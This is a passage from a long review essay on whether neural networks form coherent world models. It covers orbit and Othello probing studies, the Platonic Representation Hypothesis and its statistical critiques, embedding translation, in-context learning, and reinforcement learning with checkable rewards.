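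Pretraining had still given the networks useful information about the board. After further training to judge which color has more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The low probe scores therefore mean that, with only 100 examples, the networks didn't by default generalize based on whether two boards were the same, even though they had information about the board.

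The paper's appendix describes a small test of the reasoning models o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments, along with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they failed to connect the numbers to a law they already knew. The test used only five solar systems and one prompt format, which is too few to show how general this failure is, and all three models are now more than a year old.

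### The reply from Kepler's side

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how coordinates were split into tokens. When every bin has its own token, nothing initially tells the network that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so it has to learn the order of all 7,000 bins from the data. When they tried to recover the coordinates from the token vectors in the released orbit model, they got an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network can't compute a force that depends on the square of the distance.

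They studied the problem in a simpler setting, where a point moves back and forth along a line, and measured how the error of the learned map depends on D, the number of training tokens, and V, the number of bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

The simplest fix is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the networks that used bins.

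Even so, the network did not learn Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, its vectors encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998 for quantities such as the lengths of the ellipse's axes, but encoded the force less well, at about 0.9. It had apparently learned Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

Liu and colleagues then limited the network to the last two positions. In Newton's physics this is enough, because over a short time step Δt

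r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is the acceleration caused by gravity. A network with only two points can't fit an ellipse, but it can predict well if it computes a. The result was as they expected. The R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while that for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

This refutes the strongest reading of the original result, that a transformer trained to predict orbits learns only disconnected heuristics. Once the coordinates were usable, an ordinary transformer learned the ellipse, which is a single, coherent description of the whole orbit. This also shows that the choice of tokens can determine what a network learns, regardless of how much data it has.

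But the reply acknowledges that accurate prediction alone did not lead to Newton's law. The network with the longer window learned Kepler's version and predicted better. Newton's version appeared only after researchers who already knew the physics shortened the window to rule out Kepler's. The task was also easier than the original because every orbit in their data had the same gravitational strength, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the sun. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not its acceleration, so a network with such a short window couldn't tell a heavy sun from a light one. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which show that the network represents the force but not that it would apply the law to a new problem.

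### Heuristics in arithmetic and Othello

A model without a general rule can still get right answers by combining heuristics. Vafa and colleagues compare their results with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. For 47 + 38, one rule might favor answers in the 80s because both numbers are in a certain range, and another might favor answers that end in 5 because the last digits are 7 and 8. Neither rule adds the numbers, but together they leave only 85. With enough rules, a model would rarely make a mistake on the numbers it saw in training, but it could fail badly on longer ones.

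Researchers can examine such rules most closely in Othello-GPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, but not always, because D4 could be empty.

Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons detect a single pattern, such as an empty square with an opponent's disc next to it on a diagonal and the player's own disc beyond that.

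They then switched off the neurons that matched one pattern for one square. Outside the 16 central squares, this cut the square's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe. But the move usually kept a good part of its probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

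These neurons are weaker evidence against a world model than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. A move needs to trap discs in only one of eight directions to be legal, so a neuron that detects one such line applies part of the rule. It also needs the board as input. According to Singh and colleagues, the earlier layers build a distributed representation of the board, and the rule-based neurons are most common in the next two layers. The neuron for A4 is a better example of a shortcut, because it updates the board by a rule that can give the wrong result. The network seems to keep a board partly through such shortcuts, and it works very well on random games because the shortcuts compensate for one another's errors.

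### Training for coherent states

Some researchers have tried to get more coherent internal models by changing the training objective. In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several future tokens at each position instead of one. If two routes lead to the same place, their later tokens will be similar, so this training should make their representations more similar. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this under simplifying assumptions and shows that the method also has a drawback.

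One example has two routes, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. A small linear model trained to predict one step ahead learned only the connections in these routes. When it was also trained to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D, which is in neither route. Because C and D both lead to E, the correction for predicting E affected both, and the model learned the endpoint but became less accurate about the steps leading to it.

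To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the model's prediction of a later state toward the vector it computes after reading the intermediate tokens. They call the combination latent semantic enhancement. The table gives their results on the Manhattan shortest paths, where a score of 1 is again perfect.

| Training | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
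|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| Next 4 tokens | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 0.708 |
| Next 8 tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| Next 4 tokens, with the penalty | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 0.727 |
| Next 8 tokens, with the penalty | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

The gains were small, and distinction precision fell in every case. Training on random walks instead of shortest paths had a much larger effect in the original experiment, raising compression from 0.10 to 0.50. The random-walk model was also larger, with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million, but size cannot explain the difference because the model trained on shortest paths with traffic was just as large and scored only 0.05.

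Next-latent prediction goes further in the same direction. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that transformers have little reason to summarize the past, because attention lets them look up any earlier token when they need it. They train a small second network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token:

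hₜ, xₜ₊₁ → hₜ₊₁

At the same time, the transformer learns to produce vectors that make this possible. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and these updates are both perfect, then hₜ is a belief state. In the proof, hₜ gives the probabilities for the next token, and hₜ and that token together give hₜ₊₁. Repeating these steps gives the probabilities for the rest of the sequence without using earlier tokens again.

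The theorem doesn't guarantee compression, however. A belief state, as Teoh and colleagues define it, must keep everything in the past that helps predict the future, but it may also keep irrelevant details. Two routes to the same corner could therefore still have different vectors. Teoh and colleagues report that the method improves world modeling, reasoning and planning over ordinary training. The small network can also draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which makes text generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

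### Hiding the intermediate steps

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, made a smaller change and found a larger effect. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that obey a general rule, such as "right always undoes left". A model trained on the fact that left leads from state 1 to state 2 could infer that right leads from 2 to 1. They removed 5% of such facts from the training data and tested whether models could fill them in. Each removed fact followed from the rule and the remaining facts.

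Training on the same paths took two forms. In next-state training, the model received every state along the path. In compositional training, it received only the starting state and the actions, so it had to infer the intermediate states. With next-state training, the model fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing facts, even with 17 times as many parameters. With compositional training, it got 96% of them right on average for three kinds of rule: one action undoing another, two actions giving the same result in either order, and two actions together equaling a third.

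The same difference appeared in language models. Detkov and Thomson trained pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata. One version of the text named the middle person, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first version got only 1% of the missing facts right. With the second, they got 45% right for relations that reverse each other exactly, such as successor and predecessor, and 73% for inferring grandparents from parents. The grandparent figure calls for some caution because the training text also linked the same two people by "parent's parent". When the researchers removed such shortcuts in an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, still far above chance.

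The reversal curse is one case of a wider problem, in which a model can learn every fact it reads and still miss what follows from them. This happens partly because the text supplies the intermediate steps, so the model does not have to work them out. Othello transcripts never show the board, so Othello-GPT had to combine the moves itself, which may help explain why it learned a representation of the board. But the Manhattan routes also leave out the intermediate intersections, so hiding the state is not enough to make a model learn it when the data are narrow.

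Compositional training also had limits. It failed completely on rules such as "four left turns bring you back". It also failed on parent-child relations, because a parent can have several children. In artificial family trees, accuracy was 99% when everyone had exactly one child, but it fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child. Models also did worse on longer chains of inference. Models trained on two-step paths recovered 95% of the facts that followed directly from the data, 49% of those that required inferring another missing fact first, and 15% of those one step further away. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

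### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that each learned a single world. One reason for caution is that these networks had far more capacity than they needed. Listing every street in the Manhattan data with its direction and endpoint would take about 150,000 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the smallest Manhattan model could store over a thousand times as much. It could therefore store separate rules for common routes instead of learning a compact map. Models trained on the web don't have this spare capacity, so they should rely more on general solutions.

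That argument doesn't apply equally to everything in the web text. Arithmetic, family relations and the behavior of everyday objects appear in millions of different contexts, much as random walks approach a corner from every direction. The streets of one neighborhood, or the procedures of one company, may appear in only a few standard descriptions. The Manhattan and Othello results suggest that a large model's knowledge would be more coherent in the first kind of domain than in the second. Nobody has measured this across many domains, because the compression and distinction tests require a complete list of the true states and rules.

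Larger models fail in these ways too. GPT-4 judged the seating puzzles inconsistently even when it could reason in writing before answering, and Detkov and Thomson found the same dependence on wording in pretrained language models as in their artificial worlds. Neither result comes from a current frontier model, and the largest model that Detkov and Thomson trained is tiny by comparison.

Large models can also make up for an incoherent internal state by writing the state down. A model could list the seating arrangements that remain possible after each clue, or write a program that stores the street map and searches it for a route. Astra's code models of ARC Prize's games are an example. A system that works this way could pass a detour test even if its internal map were as faulty as those in the Manhattan experiment, provided it writes the program when it needs one.

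## Whether different models converge on the same representations

Researchers can compare models with one another without a list of the world's true states, which the compression and distinction tests require. If networks with different designs and training data form similar representations, something they share must explain the similarity, and one candidate is the world their data describe.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

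*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks become more alike internally as they improve, whatever their architecture, and even if some learn from text and others from images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a harbor and a written description of it are like two shadows of the same scene. A network that models either kind of data well enough would learn a model of the events behind both. Sutskever's remark that text is a projection of the world expresses a similar idea, but the hypothesis also predicts that different networks will converge, which researchers can test.

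Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell boats from cars could rely on the water in the background, but this wouldn't help it count the boats or judge which way they are heading. Second, two small networks may settle on different approximations because neither can represent the best solution, while two large ones are more likely to reach it. Third, although a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, deep networks tend toward simple fits, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

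These pressures would reduce the number of possible solutions, but the one that remains might not be a model of the world. It could instead be whatever best fits the data people happen to collect.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealized world, in which every event produces exactly one image and exactly one text. The networks learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time, a method known as contrastive learning. In the best solution, the similarity between the vectors for observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

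ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose gulls and boats each make up 5% of observations, and the combination of a gull and a boat makes up 2% of nearby pairs. The value is then ln(0.02/0.0025), or about 2.1. Since each event has one image and one text, the frequencies are the same in both, and so a network trained on images and a network trained on text arrive at the same number.

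Real images and texts don't match up one to one. A photograph has many correct captions, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues use themselves. They did find a similar result with real data for colors, where language models and statistics of which colors occur together in photographs both gave roughly the arrangement of colors that people perceive.

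The argument also suggests that models may converge on something quite limited. The formula describes which things occur together. Simple word embeddings capture such statistics too, which is how they can encode the rough locations of cities. An internal world model would also have to track how a situation changes, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Counting shared neighbors

Researchers can't compare the vectors of two models number by number. One model may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, and their order is arbitrary. But researchers can compare which items each model places close together. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image, they listed the ten other images with the most similar vectors, and they did the same for each caption. The mutual nearest-neighbor score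 is the average overlap between the two lists:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of image-caption pairs, k is the number of neighbors, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists for pair i. If three of the ten nearest neighbors of a harbor photograph are also among the ten nearest neighbors of its caption, that pair scores 0.3.

Two unrelated models would share some neighbors by chance. Each of the ten items on one list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other, so the lists would share about 0.1 items on average. Dividing by ten gives a chance score of k/(n − 1), or about 0.01.

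Language models with a lower loss aligned better with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. The highest alignment scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is 16 times chance, but it means the models shared fewer than two neighbors in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the gap comes from what short captions leave out. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another, and those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

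### How size inflates similarity

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger models can look more alike even if their representations have nothing in common. The problem is worst for measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

One cause is width, the length of a model's vectors. Unrelated vectors with many numbers tend to be almost perpendicular. In a table of their similarities, every item matches itself and hardly anything else, and any two such tables look alike regardless of what the items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for randomly paired items as

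√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the numbers of dimensions that the two models effectively use. For 1,024 items, this chance level is about 0.10 if both models use 100 dimensions and 0.39 if both use 400. The chance level of the neighbor score stays at 0.01 however wide the models are.

Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity score by chance. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With two 12-layer models, there are 144 comparisons that could produce a high score by luck. With two 48-layer models, there are 2,304.

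To measure these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions at random, so that any remaining similarity had to be accidental. They applied the same shuffle to every layer, took the highest score as before, and repeated this many times. The level that only 5% of these scores exceed, τ, becomes the new zero:

corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If the raw score s is 0.50 and shuffling gives a τ of 0.40, the corrected score is 0.17. Identical representations still score 1.

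Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbors no longer matched after the correction. They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are near each other.

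### Relations and distances

That comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbor score is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two by adding a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. This measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of those links that two models have in common.

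This score also survived the shuffling correction and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then reduced the weight of each shared link, or shared neighbor, according to how much its length differed between the models:

w = exp(−|ln(d_A / d_B)| / t)

Here d_A and d_B are a link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model gets a weight of 0.91 if t is 1, but only 0.39 if t is 0.1. At a t of 0.1, the neighbor score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. At 0.01, both kept less than 6%. The scores also rose less with model size as the test became stricter. They conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances.

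Shi and colleagues replied in October that the tree is a poor test of global structure. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score still mostly measures nearest neighbors.

Shi and colleagues also question the finding that global convergence disappears. The shuffling correction uses the highest score over all layers, and its chance level depends mainly on the layers that use the most dimensions. In some model families this level grew at least as fast as the raw score, so the correction removed or reversed the trend. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested.

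The results also depend on how researchers handle the few extreme values that transformers produce. Huh and colleagues cap these values before comparing vectors, which is reasonable because a handful of them can dominate every comparison. But when Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a family of language models, both CKA and the neighbor score fell with model size instead of rising, so the trend is fragile. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action (2026)* argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what would count as the same representation.

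### Broad categories and fine detail

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so the original score is a coarse test. In a collection with few cars, any two photographs of cars may be neighbors only because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest match for a car might be another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car.

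*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, so that the comparison always used the nearest 1% of items. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern and attribute at least part of the fall to the comparison becoming finer. Both results suggest that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

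Missing detail in the captions can't fully explain this. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between items, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. Language models agreed closely with one another at every caption length.

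### Translating between text models

If text models have this much in common, we should be able to convert one model's vectors into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They used embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector so that software can search for passages with similar meanings. Their translator, vec2vec, never receives the same passage encoded by both models.

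The translator was trained on vectors for a million passages from one model and vectors for a million different passages from the other. It maps both kinds of vector into a shared space and out again. Training makes the translated vectors hard to tell apart from the target model's real ones. It also requires that translating a vector into the other model's space and back return roughly the original, F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x, and that translation preserve the similarities between passages. The translator could not find the right vector for a passage unless the two collections had similar shapes.

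The table shows how often the vector closest to the result was the correct one. The first two columns of results are for questions and Wikipedia passages like those in the training data.

| Models | No translation | Translated | Translated, tweets | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
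| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE and Stella are both built on an earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched without any translation, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of convergence. Granite and GTR are much stronger evidence, because they come from different base models and their vectors never matched without translation. However, training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Successful translation also creates a security risk, since someone who steals only a database of vectors could use it to recover information about the documents.

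The results on medical records show a limit of the shared structure. Vectors translated from Granite to GTE were about as similar to the correct ones as they were on the familiar text, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 compared with 0.87, but only 8% were closest to the right record. Medical records probably resemble one another so much that a translated vector can be close to the correct one without identifying the document. These results are evidence that text models share a common structure, but they don't show that a text model shares it with a vision model or with the world.

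### Similar outputs from disordered internals

Similar vectors may also come from very different internal processes. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) challenge the belief that representations get better as networks grow, and object that researchers mostly study only the final layer. They propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that ordinary training tends to split what should be one piece of knowledge into disconnected parts and mix those parts with others that should be independent.

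A network that learned addition once for prices and again for ages would have a fractured representation of addition. If correcting the version for prices also damaged the network's French spelling, the two abilities would be entangled. Such a network could give the same answers as one with a single rule for addition until it was given a kind of problem that neither version covered. This would matter for AGI because new skills would be harder to build on scattered knowledge, and changing one ability could harm another.

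Kumar and colleagues base the hypothesis on observations from neuroevolution, where researchers develop networks by repeated selection, and from artificial life. These observations don't show how common the problem is in large language models. But the Manhattan taxi models showed that a network can contain readable information without using it coherently. A test of how a model extends its knowledge, such as the inductive bias probe, could detect this problem where a similarity score could miss it.

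### What convergence would show about AGI

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* calls the evidence that models converge overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what they converge to. It might be a representation of the world, or a result of their shared architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA (a measure of similarity between representations) of 0.612 after training, but 0.864 between models with random weights. Random weights preserve some of the similarities in the input, so sentences with many words in common may get similar vectors in both models. Training could replace this superficial similarity with a smaller but more meaningful one, so the lower score doesn't show that the models learned nothing in common. Shared architecture is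 also a weak explanation for matches between representations of images and captions, since pixels and words don't have this surface similarity.

Shared training data are harder to rule out as an explanation. People tend to notice the same things when they choose what to photograph and write about, and two models' representations could match because both learned from this selection. The models could also share a mistake that is common in their data, which would raise their similarity score.

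The scores also do not show what a shared representation stands for. Suppose two models place the same photographs of harbors close together. Both might represent harbors, or both might represent places where tourists take pictures, and their neighbor lists could be the same either way. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* makes this objection in general terms and recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks. One way to do this is to change a representation and check the effect, as in the edits to Othello-GPT's board representation.

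Even complete convergence would not make a model generally intelligent, just as two calculators that represent numbers identically can still only calculate. Huh and colleagues think their argument roughly fits the view that scale is enough to reach high levels of intelligence, though not necessarily the most efficient way to do so. In their data, language models whose representations were more similar to those of vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

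The link between language models' performance and their similarity to vision models has weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including newer ones, and found that this similarity leveled off as scores rose on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to next-token prediction. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models were most similar to each other while processing the input, before they reached an answer, and that their similarity was highest on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

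Convergence is more relevant to the building-block claim. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, which computes weighted sums of its inputs. The combined system could describe images and answer questions about them, so what the language model had learned from text was useful for a kind of input it had never received. Such a connection probably requires the two models to share only broad categories, so it could work even if their finer distinctions and the distances between their representations never match.

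## The case that pretrained knowledge and reinforcement learning add up to general intelligence

Optimists about AGI expect developers to reuse what language models learn from text in far more ways than connecting them to vision models. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and many reusable skills.
2. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to apply them to hard problems, as long as something can check its answers.
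3. Written reasoning and tools, such as search engines and programs, make up for much of what the model can't store or compute internally.
4. Most intellectual work can be checked in this way, or is similar enough to work that can.

If all four premises are true, developers could reach general intelligence by extending their current methods. Optimists state the last premise least often, but the conclusion depends on it as much as on the others.

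### Who holds this view

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that reinforcement learning had finally worked for language models. He said that with the right feedback, it could bring them to the reliability and performance of human experts, as results in competitive programming and mathematics had already shown.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defended something like the last premise in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He compared reinforcement learning to the early GPT models, which began to generalize when OpenAI replaced a narrow collection of text with a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to many other tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* also calls the combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning a promising path,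 in which pretraining supplies knowledge of the world and interaction refines it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes a middle view. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that pretraining does two largely separate things. It stores a huge amount of knowledge, and it builds general procedures for solving problems, which he calls the cognitive core. He suspects that the stored knowledge holds models back, because they rely on memory when they should reason. He would like to remove most of it and keep the core, which might eventually need only about a billion parameters and could look up facts as needed. He also considers reinforcement learning inefficient. A model may write a long solution but get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. If it was, training rewards every step, including the mistaken ones. He thought AGI was about ten years away.

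On Karpathy's view, the facts in a model matter less for AGI than the procedures it picked up while learning to predict them.

### Learning from the prompt

One such procedure is in-context learning. If a prompt contains "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a language model will usually continue with "pain", the French word for bread. The prompt doesn't tell it to translate, and its weights do not change. OpenAI drew attention to this ability with GPT-3 in 2020. Training had not targeted it directly, but many documents contain lists, repeated names and worked examples, so a model that can pick up a pattern from earlier in a document has a lower loss.

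Researchers understand one simple mechanism behind it. Suppose a story mentions a character called Zorvath Plint, a name new to the model, and later mentions "Zorvath" again. Suppose also that each name is a single token. In an early layer, an attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector at "Plint" now records that it follows "Zorvath". At the second "Zorvath", a head in a later layer attends to the earlier token that followed the same word, "Plint", and raises that token's score. This second head, called an induction head, works for any pair of tokens, so it carries out a procedure rather than recalling a stored fact.

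Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied these heads in 2022. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a document than at the 50th. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and this difference increased sharply at the same time. In small models, switching the heads off removed most in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. Some of the heads also matched words with similar meanings, not only identical ones, which is closer to what the French example requires.

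### Simulating text environments

In-context learning can also improve a model's predictions of what an action will do. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate an environment. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model must predict the exact text the real environment would return and whether the task is complete. The environments were household chores (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and software tools (StableToolBench). The table gives the percentage of exactly correct predictions. The last column shows the results for Qwen2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, after further training on records of agents performing tasks.

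| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Three examples helped a great deal in the first three environments, but some of that gain probably came from showing the model the expected wording, since a model that predicts the right event in the wrong words gets no credit. Without examples, GPT-5 scored lower than the much weaker GPT-4o mini on both ALFWorld and SciWorld, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge about everyday objects such as drawers.

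The further training used ordinary next-token prediction on between 40,000 and 160,000 records per environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains why this can teach a model both to act and to foresee results. A record of an agent at work alternates between actions and observations, and the probability of the next pair splits into two factors:

p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, g) = p(aₜ | hₜ, g) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

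Here hₜ is the history so far, g is the goal, aₜ is the action and oₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows it. The first factor is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The second is an action-conditioned world model. Li and colleagues trained only the second, by having the model predict the observation that follows each action.

They also let agents complete whole tasks inside the simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. For the trained Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to invent search results. When the simulation started with real search results, the ratio for one agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

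Narrow training data caused the same problem here as in the Manhattan taxi experiment. The records came from GPT-4o, a fairly competent agent, and the simulation was less accurate for weaker agents that did things GPT-4o would not. When the researchers trained on records from four different agents in SciWorld, the ratio for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

The simulations helped the agents. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and cannot be undone. When agents could test a purchase in the simulation up to four times before making it, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, agents that had first learned to predict the environment also did better after reinforcement learning.

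This supports the optimists' claim that developers can build on a pretrained model to get a working model of actions and their effects. But the researchers did not train a network from random weights on the same records, so we can't tell how much of the Qwen model's accuracy came from pretraining.

### How reinforcement learning uses checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model repeats three steps. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each one by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the average reward:

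J = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a problem, y is a solution that the model itself wrote, and r is 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution in proportion to the solution's value.

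Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the method fails when all eight solutions are wrong. Every reward then equals the average, every value is zero, and the problem teaches the model nothing about which solutions are better. With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

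A model with a 2% success rate has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, so it would learn from about one group of eight in seven. If its success rate were one in a million, it would almost never learn anything, and a network with random weights would succeed far less often than that. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which developers get by pretraining.

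### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The main test of what reinforcement learning adds uses the same formula. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of tries. If a base model solves a problem at least once in 100 tries, and solves it on the first try after reinforcement learning, the training may only have made an existing ability more reliable.

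*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In one training run, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

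Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single try while lowering it over many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one try rises from 2% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 tries falls from 87% to 50%. This happens because training concentrates probability on approaches that have earned rewards, and rarer approaches can disappear.

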